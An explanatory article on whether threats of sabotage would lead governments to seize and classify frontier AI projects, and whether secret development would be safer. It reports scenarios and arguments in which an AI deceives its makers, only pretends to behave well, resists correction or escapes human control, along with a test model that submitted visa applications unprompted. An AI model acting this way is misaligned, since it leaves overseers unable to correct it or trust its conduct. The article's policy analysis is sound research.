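# Military and Intelligence Takeover of AI Projects Under Threat of Attack

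## Background: AI companies, threats of attack and classified programmes

A government takes over an AI project when it gains the final say over how the project runs, whether or not it owns the company behind it. If a rival state threatens to sabotage a country's most advanced AI work, the country's government may take over because it thinks a private company cannot protect the work. It may then move the work into a classified programme, whose details only people with the state's permission may lawfully know. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether governments would respond this way. They also disagree about whether security discipline would make the engineers more careful or secrecy would hide their mistakes from anyone able to correct them.

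### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the projects that build them. In late 2026 the leading builders are private American companies. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their makers, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The guest list for a White House meeting on AI in September gives a fair idea of the wider American industry. It included executives of SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

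China is the main rival. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best model with published weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 46 on its index. The leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The gap had been 3 points on the previous version of the index.

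For now, businesses run most of the AI projects that a foreign government might want to stop. These businesses rent computing power, sell to customers abroad and compete for researchers of many nationalities. They also depend on very large data centres, which are hard to hide.

### Why a rival state might attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of why a state would attack another's AI project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival has reason to fear the project whether it goes well or badly.

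If the project succeeds, the builder has an AI that can speed up all later military invention, and might find a weapon that its rivals cannot counter. The three authors distinguish a milder outcome from a worse one. In the milder case, the builder can subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack, but nuclear deterrence still holds. In the worse case, deterrence also fails, perhaps because AI has made it possible to locate every missile submarine, and the builder can then decide what happens to its rivals. A rival government that expects either outcome may prefer to act while it still can.

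The worry that a builder could lose control of its AI centres on systems that do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one such system that works at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and human overseers might not keep up. An AI that escaped control would endanger the builder's rivals as well as the builder.

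Evidence of careful engineering might reassure a rival who expects an accident, but it would not reassure one who expects to be dominated. It could even alarm the second rival further, because a competent builder is more likely to succeed. All of this reasoning about incentives comes from people who favour Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. MAIM depends on this reasoning. Evidence is needed to show whether governments reason the same way.

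### Theft and sabotage

A sabotage threat is a state's threat to damage or disrupt a rival's AI project by covert, cyber or physical attack. Sabotage differs from theft, although both may begin with the same spy. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the builder with a working model, and the builder may never notice. A saboteur wants to make the training fail, shut down the data centre or make the finished model perform poorly, and doesn't need to steal anything. These aims can conflict, because a state that relies on stealing a rival's models has some reason to hope that the rival keeps making good ones.

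The defences overlap only in part. Vetting staff and limiting access help against both thieves and saboteurs. Spare copies of the weights protect against deletion but give thieves more places to look. Securing the weights does not protect the building from attack, and satellites can photograph it.

Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of model weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert attacks on training. This grouping makes sense for ranking hostile acts by severity, but it is a poor one for studying what governments do under threat of sabotage. Much of the supposed evidence on that question shows governments tightening security in response to theft.

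Sabotage can take the form of covert interference that makes a model turn out worse than its builders expected. Training runs are unpredictable even without an enemy, so the builders may not know whether they have suffered an attack or a bug. More escalatory forms are, in ascending order, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical strikes, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2025 that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, though data centres did come under physical attack in 2026. Covert sabotage is particularly hard to research because a government could be reacting to sabotage that it only suspects, and outsiders would see the reaction without the cause.

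### Classification, clearance and compartmentation

Governments classify information when they judge that its disclosure would harm national security. American officials label it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on the expected harm. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation and can revoke. The person must also need the particular information for their work. Managers apply this rule strictly through compartmentation, splitting a secret project so that each cleared person sees only the part their task requires.

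When engineers train an AI model under these rules, the one who prepares the data might never see the test results, and the tester might not know that the customer plans to connect the model to a weapons system. The rules are meant to ensure that a foreign intelligence service learns little by recruiting either of them. But because neither can know what information they lack, a danger that is visible only to someone who knows both the test results and the customer's plans may go unnoticed.

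AI companies also keep secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models, and their employees sign confidentiality agreements. State secrecy is therefore more fairly compared with commercial secrecy than with openness. Under state secrecy, officials decide what staff may say, and a leak can lead to prison, whereas a company could only sue. When a company sells a model, outside users also find faults in it, but a classified model might have no outside users.

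### Degrees of state control

Government control of AI companies is more likely to grow gradually, and few observers expect troops to enter their offices. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, sets out a scale with four levels of control: visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and outright nationalisation (ownership).

Visibility means officials can find out what a company is doing. In 2023 President Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. President Trump's version gives the security services a bigger role. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the country's top intelligence official heads a new federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super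 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that a defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, would build the system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its own safeguards). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's first official meeting produced no new rules, and companies still decide what to build and when to release it.

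Under conditional permission, AI companies lose some control over who can use their models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic to place its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An official told Axios that the administration acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and Anthropic had declined to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that access would begin returning on 1 July. For a few weeks, a government department had decided who could use a finished commercial product, and the stated trigger was a jailbreak rather than theft or sabotage.

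In operational integration, the company's staff and models become part of the state's own work. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers at the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, to assist with cyber operations against China. Fuller integration would include classified development, secure facilities for selected models, and officials who direct how a company uses its computing capacity. A classified programme can begin at this stage without any change in the company's ownership.

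The US government has not yet taken ownership of any leading American AI company. The closest example is the stake that the Trump administration took in the chipmaker Intel, and the president has shown interest in similar stakes in AI companies. A full takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the constitution, especially because these companies are also involved in cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. The Cairo Review expects the government to avoid a full takeover except in a crisis, and to continue with soft nationalisation, in which it gains more control over privately owned companies through contracts, access rules, export controls and security requirements.

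Ownership is a poor test of takeover, because a minority shareholder can lose every vote, while an agency that can block any release has much of the final say without owning a share. The Chinese government has less need to buy or seize its AI companies because it can influence them through party channels, security reviews, compulsory registration of models and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering", and finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies have become deeply involved in the country's military industry.

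The degree of government control over an AI project does not determine how secret it is. A state could run a project itself and publish the results, and private contractors routinely do classified work for governments. An executive order of June 2026 lets American companies voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a new model before release, with classified benchmarking. The company stays private and the model is released to the public, but some of what officials learn about its dangers may stay secret.

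### Five ways to catch a mistake

The case against moving AI into secret programmes rests largely on five practices that can expose an error before it does serious harm.

Outside scrutiny is examination by people who neither work for a project nor answer to its leaders, and who may therefore question assumptions that everyone inside shares. The claimed jailbreak of Mythos, which came from another company, is an example. Independent evaluators do some of this work by testing models or auditing a developer's safety work. The voluntary pact described in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) includes independent audits. Academics and non-profit groups also do independent safety research, in which they study how models fail in general and can discover kinds of failure that no developer had thought to test for.

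Whistleblowing gets a warning past a manager who would rather suppress it. It works best as a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Cross-border safety exchange lets a laboratory in one country learn of a fault from a laboratory in another instead of repeating it. Internal dissent takes the least effort of the five, because a colleague who objects in a meeting can stop a bad decision before anyone has acted on it.

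None of these checks is perfect in a commercial company, where a manager trying to meet a launch date can ignore an auditor or sideline a critic. The important questions are how much of each check would remain if the project were classified, and whether anything in a secret programme would replace what was lost.

### Two links in the argument

The worry about sabotage threats depends on two causal links, and either could fail without the other.

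A threat of attack leads to a classified programme only if a government believes the threat, doubts that the company can defend itself, and chooses secret state control over the alternatives. It could instead threaten retaliation, pay for better private security, spread the computing across more sites, or offer inspections to reassure the rival. It might also take control for a reason unrelated to the threat. The Cairo Review names four developments, none of them a threat of sabotage, that could move Washington towards deeper control: a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

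Arguments about incentives can show that this link is plausible. Nuclear history is a better test, because several states have built nuclear programmes under attack or the threat of it, and historians can study what those governments did next. The most direct evidence is how governments and AI companies acted in 2025 and 2026, but there is little of it, and officials do not always give their reasons. On the June export controls, for example, the Cairo Review notes that the government offered no specifics about the jailbreak. It says secret information about Chinese access to Mythos may have played some part but is unlikely to have been the main cause.

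The other link is the effect of a classified programme on how carefully people build AI, and even the direction of that effect is disputed. Vetted staff, strict procedures and freedom from commercial deadlines might reduce mistakes, but losing the five practices might increase them. This link would matter even if sabotage threats had no effect on governments, since a state that classified its AI work because it feared theft or wanted better weapons would face the same risks.

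The secret American nuclear programmes provide the longest record of how classified projects handle safety and dissent, but they were building weapons for the state from the start and had no customers to lose. Statutes establish what a cleared engineer may report and to whom, but only practice can show whether engineers dare to report it and whether anyone acts. The evidence on AI itself comes from companies' recent dealings with outside testers, foreign counterparts and their own staff, and nearly all of it concerns projects that are still in private hands.

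## Arguments on whether a threat of attack leads governments to take over AI projects

### What a company cannot do for itself

A company that a foreign state seriously intends to attack needs several things that only its own government can provide. The company can hire guards, encrypt its model weights and monitor its network for intruders, but it cannot shoot down a missile or recruit informants inside a foreign intelligence service. It has no right to read the messages its government intercepts. When hiring an engineer, it can call previous employers but cannot search government files for the engineer's contacts abroad.

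Officials attach conditions to the help they give AI companies against attack. An air force that agrees to defend a data centre will want a say in where the company builds it. Intelligence officers will share secret warnings only with people who hold a clearance, and an agency that vets staff in effect decides who may work there. No single condition amounts to a takeover, but a company under serious threat would want all of this help at once. Once officials could veto its sites, suppliers and staff, they might have the final say over the project, even if no one had planned it.

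RAND, an American policy research organisation, has supplied much of the technical detail behind this argument. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) used interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, according to the attackers that each should stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: most professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees.
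- Level 4: most routine operations by leading state hackers.
- Level 5: most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Level 5 requires a company to keep its model weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where customers are using the model. The company must also supervise everyone who enters the facility, severely restrict its choice of suppliers, arrange personal protection for its executives, maintain eight independent layers of security, and guard the weights as strictly as the US government guards Top Secret compartmented information. A company that did all this would be following many of the rules of a classified programme, even if no official had classified anything. Researchers at RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach Level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. *SL5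 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of detailed rules for this level, aims for rules that are designed for AI data centres and reduce productivity as little as possible.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the top levels. Some believed Level 3 measures would keep out any attacker, in which case companies could manage without the state. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation, in which case even a takeover would not keep the weights safe. The argument for takeover works only if the truth is somewhere between these views.

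RAND's security levels concern theft. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND study, extends the top level to malicious tampering and sabotage, and proposes a much larger role for government. The Defense Department or the Energy Department would lead construction of highly secure AI data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security, and the intelligence agencies would handle counter-intelligence. The government would first build small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not train new ones.

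Nevo doubts that companies would pay for this protection. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model and saved it for wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that did not. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Companies are therefore less likely to protect themselves adequately, but they also may not ask for the state's help, so a government that wanted Level 5 security might have to impose it.

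Even so, Nevo's proposal would not have the government take over the companies. The aim is to have the tools ready in case the country needs them. A company that trained its models in a government building would still own them and choose its own research. But officials would decide who could enter the building, and if they kept out the company's best researchers, its ownership might be worth less.

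Research ideas present a similar difficulty. In a later report, RAND applied the security levels to algorithmic insights, which help developers train better models, and judged them harder to protect than weights because they are so widely distributed. An engineer can leave with a good idea in memory even if the company limits how fast data leaves its machines. Vetting staff therefore matters more for ideas than for weights, and it is one of the things governments do best.

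### Why state help may not mean state control

Governments protect many dangerous industries without running them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examines how American security rules work in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. It proposes four approaches for AI, all of which would leave developers private.

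The strictest approach to securing AI projects would need a law from Congress. It would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards designed partly to keep out foreign states, and government inspectors could test their defences and suspend their operations. Under a milder approach, only companies that wanted to sell to the federal government would have to comply. Alternatively, the industry could certify itself, or companies could accept help with particular problems. Mitch and colleagues expect the strict approach to provide the most security and place the greatest burden on the industry.

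An official who freely used the power to suspend operations might come close to having the final say. But a regulator who can close a nuclear power station for breaking the rules doesn't normally decide how much electricity it sells. The comparison is imperfect because foreign governments might see an American AI project, unlike a power station, as an attempt to dominate the world. Still, it shows that a company can accept demanding security rules and keep control of its business.

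Mitch and colleagues also describe how the government could share its secrets with AI companies. It could give clearances to some of their staff, or it could write "tearlines", which are declassified summaries that leave out how the government learned something. Clearances allow fuller discussion, but the cleared employees need secure rooms and can't pass on what they hear. A security chief might know why a supplier was dangerous but be unable to tell the engineers who used it. Government help can therefore bring some state secrecy into a company long before anyone classifies the AI itself.

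The state may also have less to offer than the argument for takeover assumes. Government red teams, which test networks by attacking them, can use classified intelligence that private testers lack to imitate foreign spies. But Mitch and colleagues report staff shortages in these teams, and the government cut one of them in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic weapons. If they are right, the air force can offer AI projects little protection against such an attack.

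A government can still promise to retaliate for an attack on a company it doesn't control. If a rival expects severe punishment for destroying an American data centre, the promise protects the data centre whether it is privately or publicly owned.

### A single project as a target

Hendrycks and colleagues think a government would make an attack more likely by gathering its AI work into one project. Their example is the "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) proposed by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. They imagine the government using the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a desert compound full of leading researchers. Satellites would easily find the compound, and China would understand its purpose and have good reason to attack before the researchers finished.

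Putting the data centre underground would not solve the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction could take three to five times as long as usual and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool the machines and to add more chips later. A rival could sabotage the site during the extra years of building, hack into it, recruit an insider, or threaten something else the government valued.

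They also think a takeover would drive away some of the people who made the project valuable. At most American AI companies, they write, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers, and many other researchers would have trouble getting a security clearance. If the government removed them all, many would go to work abroad.

For these reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for AI companies having enough security to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle. This standard is close to RAND's Level 3, and they do not want companies to aim for security that could keep out a superpower. Under their plan, the government would help companies vet staff, share warnings about threats and require companies to test their defences. Officials would gain influence over AI companies but would not merge them into a single project.

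This advice is good if the paper is right about China, but a government might not follow it. The paper itself says competition could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind a rival. Officials who would take that risk might also risk an attack in the hope of surviving it.

### Three firms or one guarded site

Theft and sabotage can lead to different decisions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose three private firms are building equally good AI, and an attack has a 50% chance of disabling each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, a rival has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% chance of disabling all three. Now suppose the government merges the firms at one better-guarded site, which an attack has a 20% chance of disabling. The merged site is much harder to disable than any single firm, but merging raises the chance that the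 country loses everything from 12.5% to 20%.

Officials who wanted to minimize average losses would still prefer the merger, because they should expect an attack to destroy half of the country's AI capacity if it is split among three equal firms, but only a fifth if it is at one site. The case for keeping the firms apart depends on how much worse it is to lose all three than to lose one or two.

Theft differs from sabotage because a thief needs to succeed only once. If the rival has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from each firm, at least one of the three loses them 1 − 0.125 = 87.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the single site. The risk of theft is therefore a much clearer argument for merging than the risk of sabotage.

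The 12.5% figure holds only if the attacks are independent, and in practice they would not be, because AI companies rely on many of the same suppliers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of disabling all three firms through a shared supplier. If the supplier survives, each firm still has a 2 in 7 chance of failing independently, which keeps its total risk at 50%. The chance that all three fail is now 0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)³, or 31.6%. This is higher than the single site's 20%, which includes attacks through its suppliers, so the single site now looks better.

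The government could also protect the supplier and leave the firms alone. Each firm would then have only its own 2 in 7 chance of failing, and all three would fail together 2.3% of the time. The table also uses the same numbers for theft, with the shared supplier as a cloud company through which a thief could reach all three firms.

| Arrangement | Chance that sabotage disables everything | Chance that a thief gets at least one model |
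|---|---|---|
| Three independent firms | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Three firms with a shared weak supplier | 31.6% | 74.5% |
| Three firms with that supplier made safe | 2.3% | 63.6% |
| One guarded site | 20% | 20% |

In this example, merging the firms is the best protection against theft, however they depend on their suppliers. Merging is never the best protection against sabotage, although it is better than leaving a weak supplier undefended. Different numbers could change these results, and a sufficiently strong single site would be the best protection against both. The example also assumes that the rival tries equally hard in every case. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a merger would provoke an attack, the single site is a worse choice than it appears in the table.

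### Opening the project to inspection or hiding it

A threatened government might let its rival inspect the project. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project when it thinks the project is about to become dangerous, whereas under nuclear deterrence it retaliates only after an attack. A state may therefore sabotage a harmless project by mistake, so the owner of such a project has a reason to prove that it is harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

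A human inspector might learn secrets while checking a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that an AI could instead examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the project had kept to its declared limits. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

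If governments accepted these ideas, a threat of attack would lead to more outside scrutiny of AI projects, but the scrutiny would be narrow. Inspectors would check whether a project was building a forbidden model, and might have no interest in whether an ordinary one was safe. The government could also keep the project classified and admit only the inspectors. A government that expected to be attacked might worry that its rival would learn from an inspection where to strike.

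In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could instead promise massive retaliation, strengthen its AI projects against attack and deliberately make it hard for China to tell how advanced they are. China would then not know when or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements about what would provoke an attack.

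This is the most direct way a threat of sabotage could lead to a secret programme. The promise to retaliate has to come from a government, and the plan works only if employees, suppliers and outside testers keep quiet about the project's progress. A government can enforce that secrecy better than a company because it can prosecute people who leak. Hiding the data centre would be harder, though Wildeford and Delaney think developers might manage it if they could build underground or spread the computing across many places.

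Hendrycks and Khoja quote other critics, the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who point out that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. A threatened government therefore has a further reason to continue its programme and spend money on defences.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those defences would use up resources the project needed for research. They add that a state which fortified its project and refused to discuss it would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions, and that rivals who could see very little might attack too early. They prefer a gradual series of warnings and minor disruptions, which would give the builder several chances to change course.

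Their reply gives a government good reasons to regret choosing secrecy, but doesn't show that it would choose something else. To reject secrecy, the government would have to expect it to alarm the rival, and care more about that alarm than about its own protection. Domestic politics might also favour secrecy. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could accuse a president who negotiated under China's threats of giving in to blackmail, while a president who announced a secret programme to protect American AI would not face that charge.

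These arguments assume that governments take the threat seriously, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. AI progress is gradual, so a rival would struggle to say exactly which step it would not tolerate. Most people regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. The attacker would also risk a war, since the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact limits, and that attitudes will change as officials understand what superintelligence could do. If officials dismiss the threat as a bluff, however, it will give them no reason to offer inspections or take over the project.

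### How secure a project can be before sabotage stops working

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four scenarios, including state control and mutual sabotage, and rates the danger in each. Barnett and Scher work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks advanced AI will probably cause human extinction unless the world changes course.

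In the first scenario, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them. In the second, the US government takes increasingly direct control of the country's AI development and races to build superintelligence. In the third, private companies keep control of AI development and the government intervenes lightly. In the fourth, the threat of sabotage keeps AI progress slow, much as it would under MAIM.

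| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, not calculations. They want a halt, which they score best, and call the other three scenarios reckless. Readers who think AI will be easier to control would fill in the second column differently. The scores for war depend less on how hard AI is to control. Barnett and Scher think China would find private companies less alarming than a national project, and so would feel less need to race or to sabotage them.

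They also point out that mutual sabotage requires each AI project to be secure enough to keep its models away from terrorists, but insecure enough for rival states to watch it and interfere with it. On RAND's security scale, this would put the project above Level 3 and below Level 5.

A government that took over an AI project to protect it would be trying to put it beyond a rival's reach. If it succeeded, the rival could no longer carry out its threat, and MAIM would stop working. Threats of sabotage can therefore be self-defeating, because they give the other side a reason to invest in security. The rival would see the new defenses being built and might attack before they were finished, so a takeover could make the next year or two unusually dangerous even if it would eventually make the project safer.

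Barnett and Scher expect other countries to find a national AI project alarming, and say that China might respond by threatening to sabotage it. In that case the takeover would cause the threat, so evidence that threats cause takeovers would have to show that the threat came first.

They also expect governments to become more involved in AI as it becomes important to the economy and the military, even without a threat of attack. A powerful AI gives a government a reason to take control of it and gives a rival a reason to threaten an attack. A takeover and a threat could therefore occur at about the same time without either causing the other.

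### Two forecasts of state involvement

The best-known prediction of a government takeover is based more on the threat of theft than on sabotage. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected a series of startling advances to convince officials that AI would decide the balance of military power, and then that private companies could not keep its secrets from Chinese spies.

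Aschenbrenner did not think the government would need to buy the companies. He compared the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagined cloud providers, AI companies and the government working together. The core researchers, perhaps a few hundred people, would move to a secure location. This would be a state takeover without a change of ownership, and it would almost certainly involve a classified programme.

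*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is more detailed and uses invented companies. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to nationalise its AI research because it fears falling behind the United States. It gathers researchers and chips at a secure site beside a nuclear power station. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the American company's security team.

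The American president also orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project. They do little damage, because the Chinese have disconnected their site from outside networks and divided up the work inside it. The scenario appears to assume that a government can merge its AI projects and make them harder to sabotage, at least by cyberattack. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect hackers and insiders to remain a serious danger even to a data centre buried deep underground.

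In this story, nobody takes over an AI project mainly because a rival has threatened to sabotage it. The Chinese government acts because it is losing a race. The American government becomes more involved after a theft, and again after a safety scandal in which the public learns from a leaked memo that the American company's newest AI may be deceiving its makers. Officials gain a formal share in running the company only in October 2027, as a result of that scandal.

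A forecast can't show what causes takeovers, since whoever writes it chooses the causes. Aschenbrenner's forecast and *AI 2027* are still useful as a record of what people who expected state control thought would bring it about. There was every reason to include threats of sabotage in either forecast if they seemed important, but both attribute state control mainly to other causes.

By December 2026 the American government had moved some way toward what both forecasts describe, with the June export controls and the Super Intelligence Force. But the leading companies still ran their own projects, and the government had not merged them or moved their researchers to a secure site. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not arrived, and neither have the dates *AI 2027* gives for the theft and the oversight committee.

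The forecast for China in *AI 2027* is easier to check, because it has nationalisation starting in mid-2026. It fits poorly with The Cairo Review's finding of "state steering" in China, which does not change who owns the companies.

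## Arguments on whether secret state development would be more careful

### The case for discipline

A government takeover of an AI project changes who can halt dangerous work and who can check it. Aschenbrenner forecast a government project by 2027 or 2028 and thought it would make development safer, for reasons he gives in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

One argument that a single state project would be more careful is that it would remove competition between American companies. Suppose three companies are six months ahead of China but only two weeks apart from each other. If one of them stops training for three months to investigate a disturbing test result, it drops to third place. A single project could stop for the same three months and still be three months ahead of China. Aschenbrenner calls this decision to "spend some of our lead", and separate companies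 could do it only if they all agreed to.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that market incentives co-opted even the founders of those two companies, who had feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI. As an example of commercial pressure, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites Anthropic's safety policy at the time, which allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work.) If the government ran the only project, it could set one list of danger signs at which training must stop, and no American competitor could gain by ignoring it.

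Aschenbrenner argues that if Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, American precautions would no longer matter much, because everyone's safety would depend on how careful the thieves were. He therefore wants researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and less freedom to leave.

Vetting might also catch an employee who meant to misuse the AI or damage it, but it can't show whether a loyal engineer has understood a test result. Private managers also suppress warnings. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and researchers at leading AI companies, reports that executives at some of the companies had shut down their own researchers' calls for better security. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that companies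 were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. An intelligence officer in charge of the same project would probably have welcomed these warnings, because they were about spies. It is less clear that the officer would welcome a warning that the AI itself was behaving strangely.

Aschenbrenner compares private control of superintelligence to letting chief executives command nuclear weapons. He trusts the courts, laws and military traditions that have long restrained the American armed forces, and has little faith in the boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves. He writes that these boards collapsed the first time they were tested, presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single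 person or group could use the technology unchecked. A chain of command would also make a stop order easier to enforce, since an officer can discipline anyone who ignores it. The US Navy's reactor programme suggests that military secrecy and strict safety rules can go together.

Most of these benefits don't depend on hiding a model's dangers. Congress could merge the companies and put a vetted staff under a clear chain of command while the project published its safety tests. Protecting the lead does require secrecy, but mainly about the weights and training methods. Companies might slow their race without the state. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that they coordinate and collaborate on safety research while remaining separate.

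A commander with the authority to stop the work could also order it to continue. Merging the American companies would not end the race with China, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would divert time and money from safety research. Harris and Harris want a national project to keep assessing how well it can control its AI, but say it must balance this against "an imperative for speed". Officials who expected an attack on the project would also want to finish the work before the attack came.

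Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks private start-ups would do worse. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who led *AI 2027*, argues that building AGI in secret would probably end in disaster. He guessed that a company typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer, because they would fear a public backlash and faster competition, and to use the AI in the meantime to build more powerful successors.

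During those months, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AI was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Some of the decisions would be very hard. For example, they might have to judge whether the AI was only pretending to behave well, or whether to accept a proposal from engineers to retrain it so that people could probably follow its reasoning, which would take time and money and make it somewhat less capable. Kokotajlo expects the White House to ask few or no outside experts for help, because each one might leak.

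He also explains why a warning from inside might fail. If the project's leaders kept the president uninformed, a whistleblower could alarm the White House, which might shut the project down. The leaders can prevent this by going to the president first, describing the AI as powerful and dangerous, and asking for help keeping it from China. When someone later speaks out, the president's first thought will be "Traitor!" The White House could then help suppress or discredit the warning. Legal protections would help whistleblowers less if the president already saw them as enemies.

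Kokotajlo thinks a small group is especially unsuited to this job because an AI with the wrong goals, unlike an ordinary fault, might try to stop people from noticing or correcting the problem. If the AI were more capable than its makers and had wide access to their systems, one such fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He compares this with SpaceX, which can calculate a rocket's flight from well-understood physics. Its Starship rockets still kept blowing up, and the engineers learned from each explosion. AI researchers have no equivalent laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire, and they may not get a second attempt.

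Even if the AI did what its makers wanted, it would give them enormous power over everyone else. Kokotajlo worries that they might use that power to take over the government, or merely to avoid a trial for the risks they had taken.

Kokotajlo's argument applies to any secret project, including one that a company runs with the president's approval. Classification would make the secrecy easier to enforce. But he does not show that state control is dangerous in itself, and a public project that shared its evidence would avoid much of what he fears.

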